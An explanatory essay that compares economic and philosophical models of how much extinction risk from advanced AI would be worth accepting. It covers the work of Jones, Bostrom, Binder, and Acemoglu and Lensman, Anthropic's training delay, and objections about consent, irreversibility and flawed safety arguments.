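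This sharp drop occurs because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, the welfare of a person who consumes *c* times today's average is 7 − 1/*c*. Welfare is therefore 6 today, 6.5 at twice today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times. Infinite wealth would raise it to 7, only a sixth more than today. By the acceptance test, people whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level should accept a risk of no more than 14 percent to get infinite wealth. If their consumption would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, they would move closer to the ceiling anyway, and the maximum acceptable risk falls by half, to about 7 percent.

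### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones then supposed that AI might also halve the annual death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
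| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In Jones's model, a second century of life adds as much as the first, apart from a discount for coming later, whereas extra goods, such as a second car, add less and less. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and the death rate adds another 1 percent. Halving the death rate would lower the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 percent and make a steady stream of welfare worth a third more, so longer lives alone would justify a 25 percent risk. If γ is 2 or 3, extra wealth raises that figure by only a few percentage points.

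Jones counts a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and he grants that their view could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option of pausing, and after correcting an error in the code in 2025 found that a pause was best in some cases. Jones has since written *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* His earlier figures suggest that the answer could be a great deal. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years' consumption.

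### Adopting a risky technology gradually

A society rarely has to choose between using a technology everywhere and never using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy whose sectors can adopt a new technology at different times. The technology may turn out to have serious harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to give it up. Schools, for instance, might find it impossible to withdraw chatbots even after learning that they harm students. A sector should adopt the technology when

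extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI has a serious hidden harm, and that if it does, the harm has a 10 percent chance of emerging each year. The chance that the harm exists falls to about 8 percent after ten years without it emerging, and to 3 percent after twenty. Suppose also that every sector would gain one unit a year from AI and has a 50 percent chance of being unable to stop using it.

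| Sector | Loss if stuck (units) | When to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 50 | At once |
| Schools | 150 | After about 5 years |
| Electricity grid | 1,000 | After about 25 years |

This example keeps gains and losses fixed, but in the full model both grow as the technology improves. In that model, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. This is partly because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, and partly because most of the benefit from fast growth comes later, so a short delay loses little of it.

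In Jones's model, by contrast, faster growth justifies a larger risk. The results differ partly because society in his model can only accept the AI or go without its benefits, while in Acemoglu and Lensman's it can wait and learn.

Their case for waiting assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. That is plausible for some kinds of misuse, which a few early adopters would reveal, but less so for driverless cars, whose trouble with freeway construction zones became clear only on freeways. Where learning depends on use, people would learn more from small trials they can easily stop than from waiting. Years without serious harm are also weak evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.

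Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies will tend to adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If governments cannot set such taxes, they could bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

### The deaths that waiting costs

Waiting does much more harm if AI would save lives in the meantime. Bostrom applies the acceptance test to the remaining life expectancy of people now alive, which he puts at 40 years on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk of universal death would then be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

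These figures compare launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
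| By 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

For example, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people die in that year, and four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2 percent of people die because of the wait. The reduction in risk and the added deaths are nearly equal, and a short wait is best. If the risk starts at 5 percent, a year of waiting lowers it by only half a point, which is too little to justify the deaths.

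Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that might either double their remaining years or kill them. When he gives later years less weight, assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good and allows for some risk aversion, the best wait in the same example rises from 8 months to about 13. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the same assumptions reduce the best wait from 9.4 years to 8.4.

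The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose and more to gain, and may not live to see a later launch. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about poor people, for whom extra consumption is worth more.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour moving quickly towards advanced AI, but he considers only people already alive, leaves future generations for later work and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

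### Whether future people count

Counting future generations can reverse the result. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. In that model, the best time to launch AGI is when another year of safety work would raise the odds of survival no more than the other threats would lower them during that year.

Suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year, other threats carry a 0.1 percent risk each year, and a successful AI would remove those other threats. Humanity's chance of survival is highest if it waits about 22 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. Under Bostrom's basic model, the best choice with the same initial risk and rate of safety progress is to launch the AI at once. At the present rate, around 1.4 billion people would die during those 22 years.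 Their deaths are the main harm of waiting in Bostrom's calculation, but in Binder's approach they matter very little compared with all the generations that might follow.

Binder still found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. More worryingly, Binder also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks. An ageing executive or head of government might therefore prefer an earlier launch than would be best for humanity.

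Jones found that giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves lifespans unchanged. If AI doubles lifespans, it rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because every later generation also enjoys the longer lives.

That second result assumes nobody would ever reach such lifespans without AI. Suppose humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it, and a year of history is worth twice as much once people live to 200. If AI is the only way to reach that lifespan, the acceptable risk is 50 percent. If ordinary medicine would get there in a century anyway, AI improves only 100 of the 10,000 years, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.5 percent. Anyone who accepts a large risk for the sake of future people therefore needs to believe that the benefit would take a very long time to arrive without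 AI.

### A six-week delay

The size of the risk also depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that training methods, safeguards and testing can make the risks very small, so how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. No security incident prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will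 also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to research more capable ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that other research continues in the meantime, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait while AI took over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All these figures depend on one model of how AI will speed up its own development.

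The training delay may still be worthwhile, since its main purpose is to improve security and alignment. Suppose it postponed life-saving cures by two and a half days, and those cures would have prevented every death in that time. About 425,000 people would die as a result, or one in 19,000 of the world's population. For people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 19,000. Nobody has measured whether it will, but if the risk is 10 percent, the delay would need to remove only about one part in 1,900 of that risk.

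Losing ground to a less careful rival could do more harm than postponing cures. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if a careful company moves fast, but only 60 percent if someone else does. On those figures, a delay that raised a rival's chance of getting there first by 1 percentage point would lower the chance of a good outcome by 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. That is nearly forty times the loss from postponed cures. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a longer delay by one company alone could carry a serious risk of losing the lead to a less careful one.

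Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement.

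Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to test, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment. By that reasoning, Anthropic's 14-day wait, though very short, comes at a better moment than its training delay. He also warns that a pause could backfire, because work might move to secret military projects, or better chips and algorithms might accumulate and cause a dangerous jump in capabilities when the pause ends. He thinks a leading company that gives up part of its lead avoids many of these problems, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up.

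### Which input decides

Estimates of extinction risk from AI range from well under 1 percent to near certainty. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

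Those answers predate the systems of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10 percent within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. These judgements concern different events and periods, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against.

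Forecasts of the benefits also vary widely. The investor site Longport reports that Amodei expects AI might bring sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. After twenty years, growth of 2 percent makes people about one and a half times as rich, 10 percent nearly seven times and 20 percent 38 times. But if γ is 2 or more, these differences matter little, and much less than other inputs, because even infinite consumption raises Jones's limit only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

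| Verdict | Input that drives it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: risk one in three for wealth | Extra consumption keeps much of its value | A γ of 2, which cuts the total risk to 4% |
| Jones: risk 25 to 30% for wealth and long lives | AI halves the death rate | Unchanged lifespans |
| Acemoglu and Lensman: adopt gradually | Some sectors cannot switch back | Easy reversal, or harms that only wide use reveals |
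| Bostrom: accept up to 97% | AI adds over 1,300 years of life | A gain of 20 years, which cuts the limit to 33% |
| Binder's approach: wait decades in the example above | Future generations count | Counting only people now alive |

Hubinger's estimate is a forecast, which differs slightly from the risk of a single decision. But whether a one-time risk of 10 percent is acceptable depends on the expected benefits. In Jones's model with γ at 2, it is twice the acceptable risk if AI brings only 10 percent growth, and about a third of the acceptable risk if AI also doubles lifespans. Someone who expects only the growth could still decide to go ahead later, since the risk would fall below the limit in about seven years if safety research cut it by a tenth each year.

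## Objections to justification by expected benefit

All these calculations add up gains and losses across the population and favour the option with the best average result. Two objections, about consent and infinite loss, are to this way of deciding. Two others, about irreversible choices and faulty arguments, are that the method is sound but people usually put the wrong numbers in.

### Consent and distribution

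Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people whether he may risk their lives.

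The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that expected value ignores who bears a risk and who gains from it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. One repairman can stop it, but he has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in results in 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas results in 10, so the expected-value calculation favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him because the order would be unfair to him.

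Refusing would lead to about nine deaths on average, and the neighbours haven't agreed to anything either, so many people would accept the expected-benefit calculation. But the order seems much easier to defend if the repairman volunteers, even though the probabilities and the death toll stay the same. Consent therefore matters in a way that the calculation leaves out.

Requiring everyone's consent would go too far. Hansson points out that any resident could then forbid everyone else to drive in town, and neighbours could stop each other from heating with coal. His *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) argues that attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to fields such as engineering and land use planning have failed. Nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole planet while others accept it, as a patient can with an operation.

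Delay exposes people to risk without their consent too. Someone with a fatal disease has not agreed to wait for a cure. But putting people in danger is morally different from leaving them in a danger they already face. A company that declines to build a system only leaves people in existing danger. A government that bans everyone from building the system is harder to classify, because it stops people who were trying to help.

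Häggström accepts that individual vetoes are unworkable and asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would be an improvement, but an American election would include only about 4 percent of the people exposed to the risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets out Hansson's own proposal, which starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. The right has exceptions, since otherwise social life would be impossible. One exception covers fair exchanges, such as when you may drive near me and in return I may drive near you. More generally, exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Suppose two AI companies put everyone at the same risk, but one shared its medical advances with everyone and the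 other sold them only to the rich. The first would have a better case by this test, although an expected-value calculation could give both the same score if the total benefit was equal.

### Prospects or victims

Whether a system works to someone's advantage may depend on when we assess it. Philosophers have argued about this within *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so small benefits to millions cannot together outweigh one person's death. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, while *ex post* contractualists consider what happens to the eventual victims.

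Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses two cases that support opposite conclusions. In the first, from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a hundred labourers are about to till a field containing a mine that will injure one of them. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has a 1 percent chance of injury, so each one's expected harm is only a tenth of yours. On the ex ante view, you may therefore leave the mine in place. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is a mistake, because we know somebody will be injured, and not knowing who is no reason to discount the injury.

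The second case, from Johann Frick, concerns a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other has a 999 in 1,000 chance of protecting each child completely and otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. If we compare the harms that victims end up suffering, the first vaccine is better, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. But the second gives each child better prospects, and Suikkanen agrees that we should choose it.

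Adding up the harms gives the more appealing answer in both cases. The labourers' total expected harm is ten times yours, so you should remove the mine. The second vaccine is better unless a death is more than 1,000 times as bad as a paralysed leg. Contractualists still have a reason to resist adding up harms, because it would also let enough mild headaches outweigh a death.

Each contractualist view has a further problem. A rule that picked a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, so the ex ante view seems to allow it. The ex post view seems to forbid air travel, since falling aircraft parts will eventually injure somebody on the ground. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for objective chance, not for our ignorance.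 On that view the mine might differ from the vaccine, because the mine's position is already fixed.

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be injured. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can justify compensating people for the small risk but not for the injury. If the arm is worth a million dollars, the farmer would get one dollar. Endörfer thinks society owes him compensation for the harm he actually suffers, and that such compensation would make useful but risky activities easier to justify.

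That remedy suits AI systems that help most people and injure a few. Even if driverless cars prevent most crashes, they will hurt some people whom a human driver would not have hurt, and the company can pay them. After human extinction, nobody could pay or be paid. Extinction also lacks the near certainty of a victim on which the ex post view rests. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, there will most likely be no victims, and even ex post contractualists may then discount the harm.

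Launching an AI system can still worsen some people's prospects while improving the average. Suppose a launch would add two expected years of life for each of nine old people and take six from one young person. The net gain of 12 years favours the launch. A contractualist would compare the young person's loss of six years with each old person's gain of two, and so would oppose the launch.

### Choices that nobody can undo

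Comparing action now with no action ever leaves out the possibility of waiting to learn more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that could never be restored after development. They showed that preserving the land has extra value if people may later learn how much it is worth, even for a decision-maker who is neutral about risk.

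Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. The dam would bring 2 units of benefit in the first decade. After that, it would bring 20 more if the valley is ordinary, but do 14 units of harm if the valley contains something precious. The two possibilities are equally likely, and researchers will know in ten years which is true.

| Plan | First decade | Later, if ordinary | Later, if precious | Expected total |
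|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2 | 20 | −14 | 5 |
| Wait, then build whatever happens | 0 | 20 | −14 | 3 |
| Wait, then build only if ordinary | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Build now, if removal is free and complete | 2 | 20 | 0 | 12 |

Waiting for the research is worth twice as much as building now, though building now has a positive expected value and so is better than never building. Economists call the difference between deciding with the research and deciding without it, 10 − 3 = 7 units, *quasi-option value*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and the chance to learn by waiting. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it should build at once. If it would learn nothing in ten years, waiting would only lose the first decade's benefit.

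Waiting can also close options. If a neighbouring country might divert the river first, the expected value of waiting is 10 units multiplied by the chance that the river is still there. Building now is better once the chance of losing the river exceeds 50 percent. Similarly, a careful AI developer who waits might lose the lead to a careless one, and people who die during the delay lose every option they had. Option value therefore supports whichever course keeps the most valuable choices open, which may be a short delay or a small trial.

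Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns this reasoning into advice for regulators. When a harm would be irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is, they should give something up to keep the option of preventing it later. In the valley example, waiting is worth 10 units and building now is worth 5, so the government should give up at most 5 units to keep the choice open.

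Irreversibility is therefore a reason to include waiting among the options and to count what people would learn by waiting, not a reason to abandon expected value. Bostrom's waiting times and Acemoglu and Lensman's rule for gradual adoption already do this.

### An infinite loss

Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, makes a stricter objection in *Ethics Is More Important than Technology*. He discusses an old Latin maxim that abuse does not take away use. A robber can threaten people with a knife, for example, but cooks still need knives for vegetables. Green accepts the maxim for small technologies, but he holds that for those that threaten human existence, "no finite benefit can justify risking an infinite loss".

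The rule, like Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's existence, cannot rank the options if all of them carry some risk of extinction. Under it, a plan with a 10 percent chance of ending humanity is no worse than a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance. Häggström observes that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

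Green allows that keeping weapons of mass destruction for a time may be reasonable, to maintain geopolitical stability. Under his rule, this can be right only if disarming too quickly also risks extinction. Both choices then risk an infinite loss, so he needs to compare the probabilities.

One repair is to choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction and let other benefits break ties. This gives an answer, but an extreme one, since people would have to close every hospital if that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. The rule might also favour building dangerous AI. In the earlier example of Binder's approach, AI carries a 10 percent risk but would remove threats that carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year. Without AI, the total risk from those threats passes 10 percent after about 105 years. Anyone concerned only with survival over a longer period would therefore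 build the AI if there was no way to make it safer first.

Treating extinction as a very large finite loss, as Rendall does, avoids this deadlock. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". However, he declines to treat this as proof that the risk is forbidden. Including 10 quadrillion possible future people raises the expected toll to 10 billion. Some estimates of the future population are so large that even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of extinction would mean trillions of expected lives lost, and taking that literally would make it impossible to justify crossing a street.

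Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems to justify handing it over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, replies that the problem has little relevance to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That is a good answer if the estimate is 10 percent, or even half a percent, but not if someone defends a ban by citing a one-in-a-trillion risk.

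If some risk is acceptable, people have to decide how much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's answer their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI could protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk of extinction, the total risk would exceed 50 percent after 35 releases. The limit has to cover all releases combined, including rivals' models.

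### Precaution without paralysis

The strongest precautionary principles require people whose actions might be dangerous to prove that those actions are safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because inaction and regulation create risks too. A health ministry following it could not approve an AI system for diagnosis, since the system might harm patients. It could not refuse approval either, because patients might then die of diseases their doctors had missed.

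This charge does not apply to every version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle in international treaties and European law is only that governments may, and often should, act on a scientifically reasonable suspicion before they have proof. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect can delay the flight without first proving that it exists. Such a rule requires less evidence for a precaution but still lets people consider its disadvantages.

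In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends a version of the precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes and calls for precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And people sometimes face *uncertainty* rather than *risk*, meaning that they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

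The reasons about neglect and delay support expected-value reasoning, since they explain why people fall short of it. Suppose two equally credible estimates put the extinction risk from a project at 0.1 percent and 10 percent. The average is about 5 percent, so a safeguard that halved the risk would remove about 2.5 percentage points. It would be worth having even if it did as much harm in other ways as a 1 percent chance of extinction. People who dismissed the higher estimate would wrongly reject the safeguard, because the lower estimate alone would justify almost no sacrifice.

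Real uncertainty is a deeper problem, because without probabilities there is no expected value to calculate. One alternative, *maximin*, is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. But if extinction is the worst outcome of every option, maximin can't rank them either. Jonas's rule of heeding the gloomier forecast has the same problem when every option has a gloomy forecast. To choose in such cases, people need at least rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that rough and disputed expert estimates are normal in risk management, and that decision-makers must use them when doing nothing is just one of the options.

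### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very small risk estimates need a different correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

true risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

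Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

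A smaller reported figure would hardly change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano as speaking of a chance below one in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same allowance for error, the total risk would still be one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the physicists are wrong.

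A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. An analysis cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that journals would retract 1 to 10 of every 1,000 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1 to 2 percent of administrations, even though lives depend on correct doses. The flaw can also lie in the model, as in the Castle Bravo nuclear test, or in the underlying theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity.

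The safety case for an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in the United States, had such a flaw. Physicists had calculated a yearly risk below two in a billion that it would create *strangelets*, hypothetical particles that might convert the planet into a different kind of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake. They also used the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety. But observers exist only on planets that have survived, so they would see much the same evidence even in a dangerous universe. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was lower, less than one in a trillion a year, so fixing a flawed safety argument does not always raise the estimated risk.

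The formula's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are very unlikely to be available. Critics also worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the correction to their own method, and conclude that even if it has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the reported risk of one in a billion should still be read as about one in ten million.

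Researchers can reduce the correction by adding independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. With the earlier figures, the true risk falls to about two in a billion. But the arguments must not share a weakness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three safety valves in one factory hall give little protection if a single fire can destroy them all. Several copies of one AI model checking a company's safety case might all miss the same flaw. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to prove that the danger is real.

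For AI, the correction matters most if a developer reports a very small risk. It hardly changes an estimate that is already around 10 percent, and it lowers an estimate near certainty. Suppose an argument implies a 99 percent chance of disaster but has a one-in-five chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10 percent if it is flawed. The overall risk is then about 81 percent.

Forecasts of benefits need the same treatment. Bostrom's limit of 97 percent assumes that a successful superintelligence would give people 1,400 more years of life. Suppose that forecast has only a 10 percent chance of being right, and that otherwise people would live another 60 years. The average is then 194 years, compared with 40 without AI, and the limit falls only to 79 percent. The small chance of an enormous gain still accounts for most of the expected benefit, much as it does in Pascal's mugging. Jones's model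 is less sensitive to such gains when γ is 2 or more, because the value of extra wealth then has a ceiling.

### One decision and many

Hansson also questions the usual argument for relying on expected value, that it works well over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts lower expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance variations mostly cancel out over thousands of accidents. Chance cannot even out in this way for a nuclear war or human extinction, because no later decisions would make up for the loss. So the long-run argument gives no compelling reason to take a gamble with humanity just because its average result is good.

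The calculation can account for some of this worry. A 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies carries twice as many expected deaths as a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die together, so the second option is better if every death counts equally. Someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters can still prefer the first by treating a fifty-death disaster as more than 100 times as bad as a single death. A similar adjustment would lower the acceptable risk of extinction, though people would still disagree about how large the adjustment should be.

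More accurate estimates would not resolve the objection about consent. Suppose a company correctly calculated that launching a system would add decades to the average life, after allowing for irreversibility, extinction and its own mistakes. People who expected to lose from the launch could still question the company's right to decide for them.
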